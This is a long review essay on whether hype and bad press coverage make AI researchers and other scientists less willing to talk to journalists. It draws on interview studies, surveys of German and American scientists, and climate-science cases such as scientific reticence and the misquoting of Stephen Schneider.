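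Wilson first recommends that researchers explain what they mean by words such as "understand," "reason" and "hallucinate," or choose plainer ones, because these words suggest to most people that a machine has a mind. But researchers should tolerate some loose language from the public. To keep expectations realistic, they can talk about older successes, such as spam filters and search engines, which show that research takes time to become useful. Wilson also wants them to be frank about ethical failures, such as an experiment in which researchers secretly tested a chatbot's ability to persuade Reddit users. A scientist discussing such a case should be ready to explain what the researchers should have done differently, or why they should never have tried it.

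None of this advice helps with a question about human extinction. Wilson mentions that some scholars call language models an existential threat, but doesn't say how to answer a reporter who asks about it. A nervous researcher would learn how to handle the word "hallucinate" but not how to discuss the subject most likely to be illustrated with a picture of a Terminator. Wilson also suggests that conferences hold media training sessions and that universities teach students to communicate research, and either could cover such questions.

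### Speaking because the coverage is bad

Bad coverage gives some researchers a reason to speak. The clearest examples come from people who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter. For *Why They're Worried*, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) emailed 143 early signatories that spring and asked why they had signed, how far they agreed with the letter and what they thought of the state of AI. The researchers received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews.

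Chuck Anderson, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, said that the popular press and poorly reviewed publications had worried him for years. He thought they had led people to misunderstand what AI could do and think too little about its potential harm. He made this complaint about hype just after signing a public letter warning about AI. The interviewers concluded that every signatory they spoke to had hoped to improve public understanding of AI. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, called the letter "the only way" to get so much attention from the media and regulators.

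Some signatories wanted the publicity even though they disagreed with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Other critics among the signatories were more guarded. One, who had not read the whole letter and did not accept all of it, is anonymous in the study. This person was willing to sign a famous letter but not to be identified as doubting it, which suggests caution, though not necessarily about journalists. The interviewers also had everyone approve how the paper represented them, which newspapers seldom let scientists do.

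Emily Bender, whom the BBC misquoted, gives a similar reason for continuing to talk to reporters. In the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, she describes public scholarship as part of her job and interviews as a chance to get "clearer, better information out to the public." She spoke to counter hype, so more bad coverage gave her more to correct.

Some of the harshest critics of AI journalism have also helped colleagues work with journalists. In December 2019 the Royal Society ran a session on communication skills at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The speakers included two of the critics quoted earlier, Zachary Lipton and Neil Lawrence, as well as reporters from *MIT Technology Review* and *Fortune*. The Royal Society's *Communicating AI* (2020) summarizes the advice to researchers, which was to give journalists background they can use on a deadline, offer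 pictures from their own laboratories instead of stock images, and explain in a blog post what a press release leaves out.

The session's explanation for hype was that companies, universities, governments, researchers and journalists all contribute to public discussion of AI, and their incentives often favor headlines that exaggerate a single advance. It recommended that more researchers speak publicly and that they communicate better. Smith (2023), in *AI UK discussing the role and impact of science journalism*, reports that a panel at the AI UK event in 2023 similarly urged researchers to be more proactive with the media and to write blogs and comment pieces. This advice suggests that the panels thought too few researchers were already doing so, but there could be many reasons for that.

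### Has anyone refused?

The table sorts the main findings of the interviews and workshops by how researchers responded to coverage or hype.

| Study | Dislike | Change in how they speak | Refusal to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher and colleagues | Inflated hopes and unrealistic fears | More video and social media | Not reported |
| Galanos | Mostly hype, with some fear of what it leads people to expect | Some exaggerate to win funding | Not reported for the press; little interest in shaping policy |
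| Samuel and colleagues | Sensationalist reporting of AI in health | A preference for modest claims, which some audiences resist | Not reported |
| Chubb and colleagues | Both hype and doom stories | Calls for more nuance | Not reported |
| Royal Society, 2018 | Both, and Terminator pictures | Advice, but no record of behavior | Not reported |
| *Why They're Worried* | Both | Signing a public letter | Not reported |

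The specialists Galanos interviewed come closest to withdrawal. They acknowledged that people like them had little part in making AI policy, but showed little desire to change that. Galanos argues that well-known people with no technical training in AI had shaped both its public image and government policy. If so, policymakers were already hearing an unrepresentative range of views. The specialists' reluctance was about policy work, however, and Galanos does not attribute it to bad experiences with reporters.

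One well-documented refusal over doom stories involved a survey rather than the press. AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers about the future, invited about 20,000 of them to take a survey that included a question on the probability of human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He was willing to have *Scientific American* print his objection, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." His refusal also suggests that any survey about press coverage of catastrophic risk may miss the people most irritated by the subject.

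People who do discuss catastrophe with reporters have had mixed experiences. *Talking to journalists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is by someone who has given interviews on many subjects, including AI destroying the world. The writer considers why journalists seem to have treated other people worse, and whether this is because different people meet different journalists or because some people are more likable. One commenter was much more suspicious, and thought the *New Yorker* was making a deniable insult when it described Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as "a bearded guy with a fedora".

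That complaint is about ridicule rather than sensationalism. A profile can report someone's warning accurately and still make the person look silly. Ridicule might well deter academics more than a lurid headline would, because they depend on their colleagues taking them seriously. The interview studies contain little about ridicule.

No published survey, including those of 2025 and 2026, seems to have asked AI researchers whether they have turned down interviews because of how they expected the press to treat them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.1 percent of the 4,260 researchers surveyed in 2024 named hype as their main worry about AI, but it reports nothing about declined interviews. Earlier surveys asked for forecasts or opinions on risks, benefits and regulation. The German survey of scientists by Marcinkowski and colleagues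 did measure willingness to talk to the media, but nobody appears to have repeated it with AI researchers.

A survey could easily ask researchers whether a journalist had requested an interview in the past two years, whether they had declined, and why. The possible answers should include lack of time, lack of expertise and an employer's rules, because someone offered only "distrust of the media" may choose it for lack of a better option. The survey should also ask what the interview was to be about, since a computer-vision specialist who declines to discuss extinction may simply know little about it.

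### Who answered, and when

Most of these interviewers did not set out to study catastrophic risk. Gallagher asked about communication, Galanos about promises and funding, and Samuel and colleagues about AI in public health, where reporters probably seldom ask about human extinction. Chubb and colleagues discussed superintelligence, but as a kind of story, and their participants included scholars of literature, education and media as well as computer scientists. The pause-letter interviews covered catastrophe directly, but only included people who had already signed a public statement about it.

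The interviews are also old by the standards of the field. The 2018 workshops and the interviews by Galanos, Samuel and colleagues, and Chubb and colleagues all took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and there was far less coverage of AI then. Gallagher's interviews took place both before and after that date, but the published summaries do not compare the earlier ones with the later ones. The pause-letter interviews took place within weeks of the letter, when attention was unusually high. If researchers have become wary of reporters in the years since, these interviews would not show it.

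Samples this small could easily miss researchers who have turned down interviews because of bad coverage. If one AI researcher in ten had done so, a random sample of 18 would include none of them about 15 percent of the time, and a sample of 25 about 7 percent of the time. The samples were also not random. Several of the people Chubb and colleagues approached never replied, and neither did most of the pause-letter signatories. Researchers who avoid journalists may also ignore emails from academics, although a promise of anonymity should help. Some of Galanos's interviewees, however, insisted on being named.

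Gallagher's 108 interviews are a better source. If one in ten researchers had refused an interview over bad coverage, a random sample of that size should include about 11 of them. Some refusals may have come up even if he didn't ask about them, since people who spend an hour discussing hype are likely to mention their dealings with reporters. Searching the transcripts for declined interviews would take much less work than starting a new study, and could show whether researchers gave different reasons for declining before and after ChatGPT.

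## Do scientists in other fields withdraw after bad coverage?

Scientists in other fields who are unhappy with the press say they are slightly less willing to talk to journalists, but bad coverage may not be the reason. Almost all scientists see a risk of being misquoted, yet few of those who have given interviews are unhappy with how their latest one turned out.

### Discontent and willingness in Germany

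The German survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues comes closest to a test of deterrence. They emailed a random sample of scientists who had recently published a peer-reviewed article. About 45,700 scientists received the invitation, and 9.0 percent of them completed the questionnaire in April and May 2023, around the time the World Health Organization announced the end of the COVID-19 pandemic. The final sample of 4,089 ranged from doctoral students to professors, and more than a third worked in the life sciences.

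The researchers measured discontent by asking respondents how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with two statements: that coverage of the role of science in the pandemic "did not meet my standards," and that they disliked how journalists had treated some scientists. The average was 3.5, which leans toward discontent.

To measure trust, they asked each respondent to imagine an interview request from one randomly chosen kind of outlet: a tabloid, a local newspaper, a national newspaper, a public broadcaster or a commercial broadcaster. Respondents then rated their confidence that the journalist would meet 17 expectations, such as reporting their information correctly. They were least confident that the journalist would concentrate on the right facts (2.3 out of 5 on average). Willingness to engage averaged 2.9 out of 5.

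Marcinkowski and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which discontent lowers trust and low trust reduces willingness. They also included a link between discontent and willingness that doesn't depend on trust. They measured each link in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

A scientist who was one standard deviation more discontented than another (about 0.9 points on the five-point scale) was on average about 0.2 points less willing to talk to journalists. The total effect of discontent on willingness was −0.166, of which −0.104 was mediated by trust.

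That difference is small. If one scientist is a standard deviation more discontented than another, the more discontented one will be less willing about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, assuming the answers follow a bell curve. Discontent and trust together account for only about 8 percent of the variation in willingness.

A small average drop could still reflect a large effect on a few people. Average willingness to give interviews would fall by 0.2 points if every scientist became slightly less willing, but also if one in ten dropped by two points and the rest did not change. Only the second pattern would be likely to make many scientists stop speaking publicly, and the published averages do not distinguish between the two.

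### Did the coverage cause the reluctance?

Marcinkowski and colleagues suggest that the pandemic made scientists less willing to speak to the media, though they acknowledge that a one-time survey cannot establish this. Their model fits the data well, but the fit doesn't show which factor causes which. All three factors in the model are linked to one another, so a model in which reluctance causes distrust, and distrust causes discontent, would fit exactly as well.

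Something else could also have caused both the discontent and the reluctance. For instance, scientists who had seen colleagues harassed during the pandemic might have blamed the press for stirring up hostility and also wanted to stay out of public view. They would then have been avoiding angry members of the public, and better journalism might not have brought them back.

Scientists' low trust in the media also long predates the pandemic. Marcinkowski and colleagues cite a survey of American journalists and scientists, reported in *Science* in 1998. Of the scientists, 11 percent had high trust in the press and 22 percent had none. For television, 2 percent had high trust and 48 percent had none. The German and American questions were too different to show whether trust has fallen since then.

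The questions about discontent also make the results harder to apply to sensational coverage. They were about pandemic coverage in general, which a scientist could have found substandard because it was too alarming, too reassuring, too deferential to experts or too hostile to them. Respondents did not have to say whether a journalist had ever misquoted them. The two questions also overlapped less than the researchers' own guideline recommends, possibly because anger about inaccurate reporting and sympathy for a mistreated colleague are different grievances.

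The low response rate makes it harder to know how common reluctance is. Scientists who avoid journalists may have ignored a questionnaire about journalists, in which case the true average willingness would be below 2.9. The low response rate could also have distorted the link between discontent and willingness. For example, if the scientists who responded were mainly media enthusiasts and people with a grievance, the link would look stronger than it is among scientists in general.

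Finally, the survey recorded what scientists said they would do, and nobody has checked their answers against the interviews they went on to give.

### Tabloids and other outlets

Respondents trusted tabloids far less than other outlets. The table gives their average confidence in two aspects of reporting, on the scale from 1 to 5, and the strength of the links in the model, in standard deviations.

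| Outlet in the imagined request | Confidence in accurate reporting | Confidence in choice of facts | Link from discontent to trust | Link from trust to willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabloid | 1.88 | 1.72 | −0.26 | 0.12 |
| Local newspaper | 2.66 | 2.37 | −0.42 | 0.36 |
| National newspaper | 2.83 | 2.54 | −0.52 | 0.33 |
| Public broadcaster | 2.70 | 2.40 | −0.46 | 0.30 |
| Commercial broadcaster | 2.65 | 2.38 | −0.48 | 0.38 |

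Scientists' discontent with coverage had the weakest link with trust in tabloids and the strongest with trust in national newspapers. Marcinkowski and colleagues attribute this to scientists' already low expectations of tabloids, which left little room for disappointment. If the same is true of AI researchers, a lurid tabloid story about killer robots may damage their trust less than a distorted story in a newspaper they respect.

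The tabloid group was also the only one in which discontent had a clear direct link with willingness (−0.19), separate from trust. The survey's design may explain this better than any special deterrent effect of tabloids. Everyone answered the same questions about the pandemic and about willingness to talk to "the news media." Only the trust questions differed, and scientists were assigned to them at random. A scientist who would never speak to a tabloid may be happy to speak to a broadcaster, so distrust of tabloids is a poor predictor of willingness in general. Most of the link between discontent and willingness therefore appears as direct in the model.

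### Fear of misquotation and experience of it

Hans Peter Peters of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany and his colleagues surveyed 1,354 researchers in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States about their dealings with journalists, and published the results in *Science* in 2008. All worked on epidemiology or stem cells, two subjects that journalists like. The response rate was 43 percent, and *Scientific Sources and the Mass Media* (Peters 2012) reports no sign of a strong bias in who answered.

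According to CORDIS's *Scientists' contacts with media mostly positive, survey reveals*, 90 percent of respondents were concerned about being misquoted when dealing with the media, and 80 percent were concerned about the unpredictability of journalists. But 57 percent were mostly pleased with their most recent media contact, and only 6 percent were mostly dissatisfied. Respondents tended to agree that the journalist had listened to them and explained their research well, and to disagree that the journalist had distorted their statements. Almost half thought that media work had mostly helped their careers, while 3 percent thought it had mostly hurt them.

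The question about the latest contact helps in studying deterrence, although Peters and his colleagues did not design it for that. If a scientist had stopped speaking to journalists after a bad article, that article would have been the scientist's latest contact. The 6 percent should therefore include any respondents who had quit after a recent experience they considered mostly bad. It is an upper limit on their share, because some of the 6 percent had presumably not quit. The limit does not cover scientists who had quit years earlier, who quit after a mixed experience, or who did not return the questionnaire.

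Peters reports that 59 percent of these researchers had been in contact with the media in the previous three years, while *Scientists heart journalists?* (Yong, 2008) gives 69 percent. About 30 percent had been in contact at least six times. Peters found that researchers' attitudes toward public communication were only weakly related to how often they dealt with the media. Holding a leadership position and publishing many papers predicted media contact much better. He argued that research institutions now expect their leading scientists to speak to journalists, so a laboratory director who dislikes interviews may give them anyway.

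Peters (2014), in *The Two Cultures*, reports that scientists surveyed in Europe, Asia and the Americas mostly rated their experiences with journalists as good, despite frequent minor inaccuracies. But his overview concentrates on routine interactions and explicitly leaves out controversial fields and highly visible popularizers. These results may therefore be too optimistic for AI researchers who discuss catastrophic risk. A stem-cell researcher with a promising result can usually expect a friendly article, whereas someone who warns of human extinction may get one that invokes the Terminator.

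There is some evidence that researchers can have good experiences with the media even on a topic as controversial as the pandemic. Marcinkowski and colleagues cite a study of COVID-19 researchers in Italy, Portugal and Spain, most of whom had worked with the media during the pandemic and rated the experience positively, though they still worried about sensationalism.

### What predicts willingness?

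American scientists' willingness to give interviews depended mainly on whether they expected to enjoy them. *Understanding Scientists' Willingness to Engage* (Besley, Dudo and colleagues, 2018) surveyed members of seven scientific societies in 2015 and 2016 and asked 1,065 of them about media interviews. In each of the four societies asked about interviews, more than half of the respondents placed themselves on the willing side of a seven-point scale.

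Each extra point of expected enjoyment, also on a seven-point scale, roughly doubled the odds that a scientist would rate their willingness higher. Having given interviews more often in the past had a similar effect. Other beliefs mattered less. Each extra point of agreement that interviews could make a difference in the world raised the odds by 14 percent, and each extra point of feeling short of time lowered them by 17 percent. Believing that colleagues would approve raised the odds by 15 percent, a modest effect given how well known the Sagan effect is. Scientists' opinions of their audience and of their own skill made no clear difference.

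Expected enjoyment was the strongest predictor of willingness, but this is hard to interpret because people are generally willing to do things they expect to enjoy. It may also include the fear of bad coverage, since someone who expects a reporter to distort their work is unlikely to expect to enjoy the experience. Besley and colleagues did not ask separately about trust in journalists or misquotation, so their results can't show how much scientists expected to dislike the experience because of the press rather than, say, shyness. The response rates were low here too, at 6 to 16 percent depending on the society.

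The survey suggests that good experiences matter as well as bad ones. Scientists who had given more interviews were more willing to give others, which would be surprising if contact with the press usually put people off. Self-selection must explain some of this, because scientists who dislike interviews give fewer of them.

Experienced medical experts also keep talking to journalists despite serious complaints about them. For *Medicine and the media* (2019), Larsson, Appel and colleagues surveyed 600 people whom major news outlets had quoted or interviewed on medical subjects in 2009, and 118 answered. Most said exaggerated headlines and short deadlines were obstacles to good coverage. Yet 51 percent of respondents were in contact with journalists at least ten times a year, and only 1 percent said they never were. Errors in a published story had prompted about half to contact the media with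 corrections.

The sample was skewed toward experts who were friendly to the press. Everyone in it had already appeared in the news, and experts who had since tired of journalists had little reason to fill in a questionnaire about them. The survey shows that experts can complain strongly and still give frequent interviews, but it is weak evidence of how many have stopped talking to journalists.

Larsson and colleagues also held focus groups with 14 experts, whose main worry was headlines. "The headlines are very dangerous because they are made in the last second," one said. Some had responded by insisting on approving their quotations or asking for the questions in advance. One had kept information from a journalist because they feared the media would misuse it and perhaps hurt vulnerable patients. All of the experts were still giving interviews, so they had become cautious rather than been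 deterred, though in the last case readers missed information the expert had.

### How fear and good experience fit together

Scientists can reasonably fear being misquoted in a national newspaper even if it seldom happens, because a misquotation is public, hard to correct and embarrassing in front of colleagues. The 90 percent who named this risk in the survey by Peters and his colleagues did not necessarily expect it to happen to them.

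A department with a reasonable amount of press contact is also likely to have a story about a bad interview, even if such interviews are rare. Suppose that 6 percent of interviews leave the scientist dissatisfied, and that interviews are independent of one another. If ten people in a department have given one interview each, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one went badly. After 20 interviews, the chance is 71 percent.

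Bad experiences with the media also make more interesting stories than interviews that went well, so people repeat them more often. Steve Miller of University College London, one of Peters's co-authors, told CORDIS that he had often heard researchers describe someone they knew "having a bad time with the media," and the survey results surprised him.

Scientists rated coverage of their own work more highly than coverage of science in general, and Yong suggests several reasons for the gap. The survey included only published scientists, while some of the worst science stories come from unpublished reports and lobbying groups. A journalist can also report one study accurately but mislead readers by ignoring all the others on the subject. And people who already think badly of science journalism may remember bad articles and forget adequate ones.

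The gap matters for the German results because Marcinkowski and colleagues asked about coverage in general, which scientists tend to judge harshly, while Peters and colleagues asked about personal experience, which they tend to judge favorably. German scientists could therefore be unhappy with how the press covered the pandemic but satisfied with their own interviews.

Fear may be one reason scientists' experience with reporters is mostly good. Nervous scientists prepare more carefully, ask to check their quotations and turn down reporters who seem likely to cause trouble. If so, scientists report high satisfaction partly because fear deterred them from the interviews most likely to go wrong. None of these surveys counted the interviews that scientists declined.

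### Scientists with no experience of journalists

Scientists who have never given an interview cannot check the stories they hear about the press against their own experience. In a 2014 survey of 3,748 American members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), Pew Research Center's *How Scientists Engage the Public* found that 51 percent had at least some contact with reporters about research findings, so about half had little or none. Of all respondents, 79 percent thought it was a major problem for science that news reports did not separate well-founded findings from others.

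Young scientists are especially likely to depend on other people's stories about dealing with the press. In Pew's survey, mid-career and older scientists were the most likely to speak to reporters. Earle Holland, who worked in research communications at Ohio State University, wrote for the National Association of Science Writers (NASW) in 2008 that older colleagues' bad encounters with reporters still contributed to young researchers' hesitance. This is one press officer's impression, but it fits what Miller heard from researchers.

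Junior scientists may also have more to lose. Bee (2008) discusses the survey by Peters and his colleagues in a blog post, *Scientists and the Mass Media*, and quotes their finding that most concerns about the media had little to do with rank. The exception was possible criticism from the head of the department or organization, which mattered somewhat more to researchers with no management position and few publications. A graduate student who has heard an alarming story about a reporter has a further reason to decline an interview if they don't know what their professor would think.

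The German survey could have missed an effect specific to scientists who know journalists only by reputation. Marcinkowski and colleagues asked respondents to judge journalists "based on what you have experienced or heard," and the published results do not separate what respondents had experienced from what they had heard. Comparing scientists who had given interviews with those who had not would show whether discontent with the press is linked to a larger drop in willingness to speak publicly in the second group.

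Reluctance based on other people's stories might not be visible for years, because journalists mostly call senior researchers. A doctoral student who decides never to give interviews has nothing to refuse until someone asks for one. This reluctance may also be easier to reverse than reluctance based on a real misquotation, because a single ordinary interview could contradict the story behind it. Besley and colleagues suggest that communication training should include scientists' accounts of interviews that went well, which would at least give beginners some good examples to weigh against the bad ones.

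## Did media treatment make climate scientists more cautious?

Some climate scientists say that hostile or misleading coverage has made them more careful about what they say and to whom. But in the best-known explanations of why climate scientists understate bad news, the main causes are the habits of science and attacks by political opponents. In these accounts, the press contributes mainly by spreading accusations that scientists are alarmist, and hardly at all by exaggerating their findings.

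### Scientific reticence

In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007), the NASA climate scientist James Hansen recalls facing a lawyer for car manufacturers in a lawsuit against California's air regulator. Hansen had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a meter this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen could not think of one on the spot, although experts had seemed deeply worried in conversations and emails with him.

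Hansen suggests several reasons for scientists' public silence. Science rewards skepticism, and journals accept papers more readily if they are full of caveats. Scientists who play down dangers also seemed to him to get funding more easily. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticized the paper. When John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could collapse, Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative. Hansen also thinks scientists worry more about "crying wolf" than about "fiddling while Rome burns", because the embarrassment of a false alarm comes sooner.

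Press coverage is not on this list. The essay mentions journalists mainly in discussing a 1989 *Science* article headlined "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat." Hansen had told Congress that human-caused warming was under way, and the article reported on a conference where other scientists discussed his claim. A friend from his hometown read it and concluded that he had been wrong, but participants had told the reporter that most of them would probably agree with Hansen in a secret ballot. They were bothered that he was "telling Congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves." The article can't have caused this reluctance, because the scientists already felt it when they spoke to the reporter. Hansen thought the reporter had done a good job.

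All of this is one scientist's experience, and Hansen concedes that he could not see how to prove that reticence existed.

### Erring on the side of least drama

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues looked for firmer evidence by reviewing studies that compared old projections with what happened. Most of the projections came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

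| Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year (2001 report) | It rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| A range of temperature increases after 1990 (2001 report) | 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range |
| Arctic summer sea ice would shrink (models in the 2007 report) | In 2007 it shrank to less than any of the models had simulated |
| Temperature and sea level in the IPCC's first report | Both rose less than the report's main projections |

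Except in its first report, the IPCC's projections had mostly been about right or too optimistic. Brysse and colleagues call this pattern "erring on the side of least drama." They think scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one because people in their profession value restraint and distrust emotion. Conventional statistical methods have a similar bias, since they limit false positives more strictly than false negatives.

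The record is suggestive, but it can't show why the projections were too low. Several of the studies used overlapping data, and they covered a small share of climate scientists' projections. Scientists can also underestimate a change because their models leave out something important, even if they give no thought to how the result will sound.

Brysse and colleagues argue that professional norms matter even without outside pressure. They point to the 1980s, when many paleontologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, and one of them wrote that colleagues preferred explanations with "minimum astonishment." No industry stood to lose money if the meteorite theory was right, and no politicians were attacking its supporters.

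Their best evidence that the press can make scientists cautious comes from research on the ozone layer. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. *The Washington Times* accused NASA of raising a false alarm for ideological reasons, and *The Wall Street Journal* called the episode a blow to the agency's credibility. An unnamed NASA spokesman then said the agency would not put out another press release "until we have a complete story to tell."

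In this case, bad press clearly led to a stated policy of saying less. However, the newspapers criticized NASA for sounding too dramatic rather than exaggerating what it had said. Either kind of coverage might lead scientists to choose duller words, but if journalists stopped exaggerating, they would remove only one of these pressures.

Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists who had worked on ozone and climate assessments. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in recent IPCC reports. He attributed this to the danger of losing credibility through false alarms. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to IPCC reports, thought the attacks on Ben Santer had made later contributors more careful. The fossil fuel industry had vilified Santer for leading the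 chapter of a 1995 report that attributed global warming to human activity.

Other scholars have argued that political attacks reached climate scientists largely through the North American press, which repeated them. Brysse and colleagues accept that the attacks may have contributed to scientists' underestimates of climate change, but treat them as a secondary cause. They note that the IPCC's members come from all over the world, while the fiercest attacks were in the United States, and that the underestimates began before attacks spread to other countries.

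### Seepage

In *Seepage*, Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) put more blame on political opponents. They argue that people who reject climate science influence even the scientists refuting them. Shaping Tomorrow's World's summary for general readers, also titled *Seepage*, defines the term as scientists unwittingly adopting outsiders' language or assumptions without a good scientific reason.

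The summary describes three psychological mechanisms. Scientists who know that others stereotype them as alarmists may play down a threat to avoid confirming the stereotype. When a minority opinion is widely publicized, people in the majority may wrongly think that few others agree with them and keep quiet. And people tend to underestimate how much persuasive messages affect them, so scientists may not notice when they are being influenced.

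As evidence, Lewandowsky and colleagues examined research on the supposed "pause" in global warming after 1998. Warming had only slowed, but opponents of climate policy said it had stopped. Scientists then wrote many papers about the slowdown, and some called it a "pause." They had been much less interested in explaining the unusually fast warming in the years before 2007. According to Lewandowsky's team, quoted in Pacific Standard's *Climate Change Denial Is Also Impacting Scientists Themselves*, the difference arose because no significant groups were misrepresenting the science "from the side of exaggeration."

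There are more innocent explanations for scientists' interest in the slowdown. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research claiming 'pause' in global temperature increase never existed*, Richard Betts of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, argued that scientists should be free to investigate interesting phenomena. He also pointed out that governments had become more interested in forecasts for the next decade or so, which they needed to plan for a changing climate. In *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, Stephan Lewandowsky agreed with Betts about this interest but thought it had nothing to do with seepage. It seems relevant, though, because it gives scientists a reason to study short-term changes other than pressure from their opponents. A later commentary by Fyfe and colleagues, described in Climate Lab Book's *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*,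 argued that the slowdown was real enough to deserve study.

Seepage also seems to have affected scientists' wording more than their conclusions. Lewandowsky acknowledges that every paper on the "pause" concluded that human-caused warming was continuing.

In a rare first-person admission, Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, responded to the study by saying that people had attacked him for his public statements and that he couldn't help thinking this "causes me to water down what I say." He was still making public statements, so this is caution rather than deterrence. He didn't say whether journalists had any part in the attacks.

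The three accounts give the press different roles, all of them minor.

| Account | What scientists do | Main cause | Role of the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen | Keep their worst fears private | Scientific caution, peer review and funding | None named |
| Brysse and colleagues | Demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions | Professional norms, reinforced by political attacks | Mocks failed warnings and repeats critics' attacks |
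| Lewandowsky and colleagues | Adopt their opponents' language and assumptions | Political attacks, including campaigns by vested interests | Some outlets spread misleading claims |

### Could the restraint be good science?

In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the NASA climate modeler Gavin Schmidt (2019) calls the evidence that climate scientists err on the side of least drama "weak tea." He thinks the examples show a preference for numbers over qualitative judgments, and some poorly worded predictions, but no fear of drama. Plenty of scientists have made dramatic forecasts. Some predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and others predicted that the planet would soon cool. Schmidt criticized the sea-ice forecasts because they had no physical basis, and he does not want that criticism mistaken for timidity.

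Hansen's forecast shows why a careful colleague might have declined to endorse him. He supposed that melting ice sheets would add one centimeter to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade, which produces a rise of about five meters this century. He admitted he could not prove the doubling time was right, but was confident his estimate was far better than one based on steady melting. Scientists writing on the climate blog RealClimate (2008) thought it reasonable to consider very fast rises, but objected to presenting a hypothesis as a supported theory before anyone had tested it properly.

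The IPCC was cautious in its 2007 report, which projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters. Its authors did not trust the available models of how ice sheets might speed up, so they left future acceleration out of that range and said so. Richard Alley, a lead author, recalled that many people wanted them to extrapolate but "we dug our heels in." Several authors later told Brysse and colleagues that this was the best judgment they could have made at the time.

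The decision was defensible, but it still misled people. Hansen notes that journalists reported a "reduced" forecast because the new range looked lower than the one in the previous report. An accurate number that leaves out something important can mislead readers even when the omission is stated beside it. In this case the press made the danger sound smaller than scientists feared, so misleading coverage of a catastrophe is not always sensational.

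Even Hansen thought reticence was appropriate for the IPCC, since a document written on behalf of thousands of scientists has to be worded carefully. He wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to produce a separate report in plain language about the threat from the ice sheets.

Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in Potsdam, replied to Schmidt that few scientists make dramatic predictions. He said that those who do risk ridicule from colleagues, public attacks and a loss of credibility, so it is safer to stay in the moderate mainstream. Schmidt admits that his side of the argument is hard to prove too, because reticent scientists are unlikely to say that they are holding back. He also considers whether scientists play down the worst cases to keep the public hopeful, but finds little evidence that they do.

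Climate scientists don't seem to avoid the subject of catastrophe when the press raises it, whether or not they are reticent in their papers. After *New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth," a widely read article about worst-case warming, the climate scientists Michael Mann and Kate Marvel discussed it in public with its author.

### The Schneider quotation

The climatologist Stephen Schneider had a much worse experience with the media than most scientists do. In 1989 he told *Discover* magazine that scientists must tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but that they also want to help prevent a disaster, which requires public support and therefore media coverage. He said this meant scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and mention few of their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind," a phrase he had already used in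 a 1988 editorial (Schneider, 1988). He said each scientist had to choose a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

Critics often left out the last sentence. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) reproduces a version from a *Detroit News* editorial that also omits the "double ethical bind" and the promise to tell the whole truth, leaving what sounds like advice to frighten people.

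In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in *APS News*, the newspaper of the American Physical Society. He attributed to Schneider the sentence "Scientists should consider stretching the truth," which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor about the error only after the issue had been printed. Schneider replied in the newspaper with the full quotation, marking what Simon had used and what he had added. He explained that he had been complaining about sound bites, which give a scientist too little time to describe either the dangers or the doubts.

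Schneider's solution was to keep talking and write more. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He also thought scientists should publish their views at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats. Thirteen years later, he was still explaining the quotation and told the student who wrote ClimateSight that it was "a major misquote."

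Opponents misreported the remark by cutting it after *Discover* had printed it in full, so the interviewer was not to blame. Checking every quotation before publication would not protect an AI researcher from this. Accurate quotation would not have satisfied everyone either. Several readers who commented on ClimateSight thought the full version was almost as bad, because it still described a conflict between honesty and effectiveness.

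Brysse and colleagues suggest that attacks like these could have frightened other scientists into understating their results. That is plausible, but Schneider himself responded to being misquoted by explaining more.

### What researchers say they do

*Climate stories* (Sharman and Howarth, 2015) gives a better idea of how common such persistence is. It draws on interviews with 22 climate scientists and climate skeptics about why they took part in the public argument. People on both sides described a sense of duty, which could keep scientists talking to reporters they distrust. But everyone in the study had chosen to take part, so it can't show how many others had stayed away.

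A more recent study, Mendy and Karlsson's *Coping with an antagonistic climate* (2025), did not select researchers for their public role. Mendy and Karlsson invited more than 50 people in Sweden, mostly holders of large grants for climate-related research, and interviewed 30 of them between October 2023 and January 2024. Twenty-one of the interviewees had experienced a troubling encounter with the public or another outside group, or had seen a close colleague go through one.

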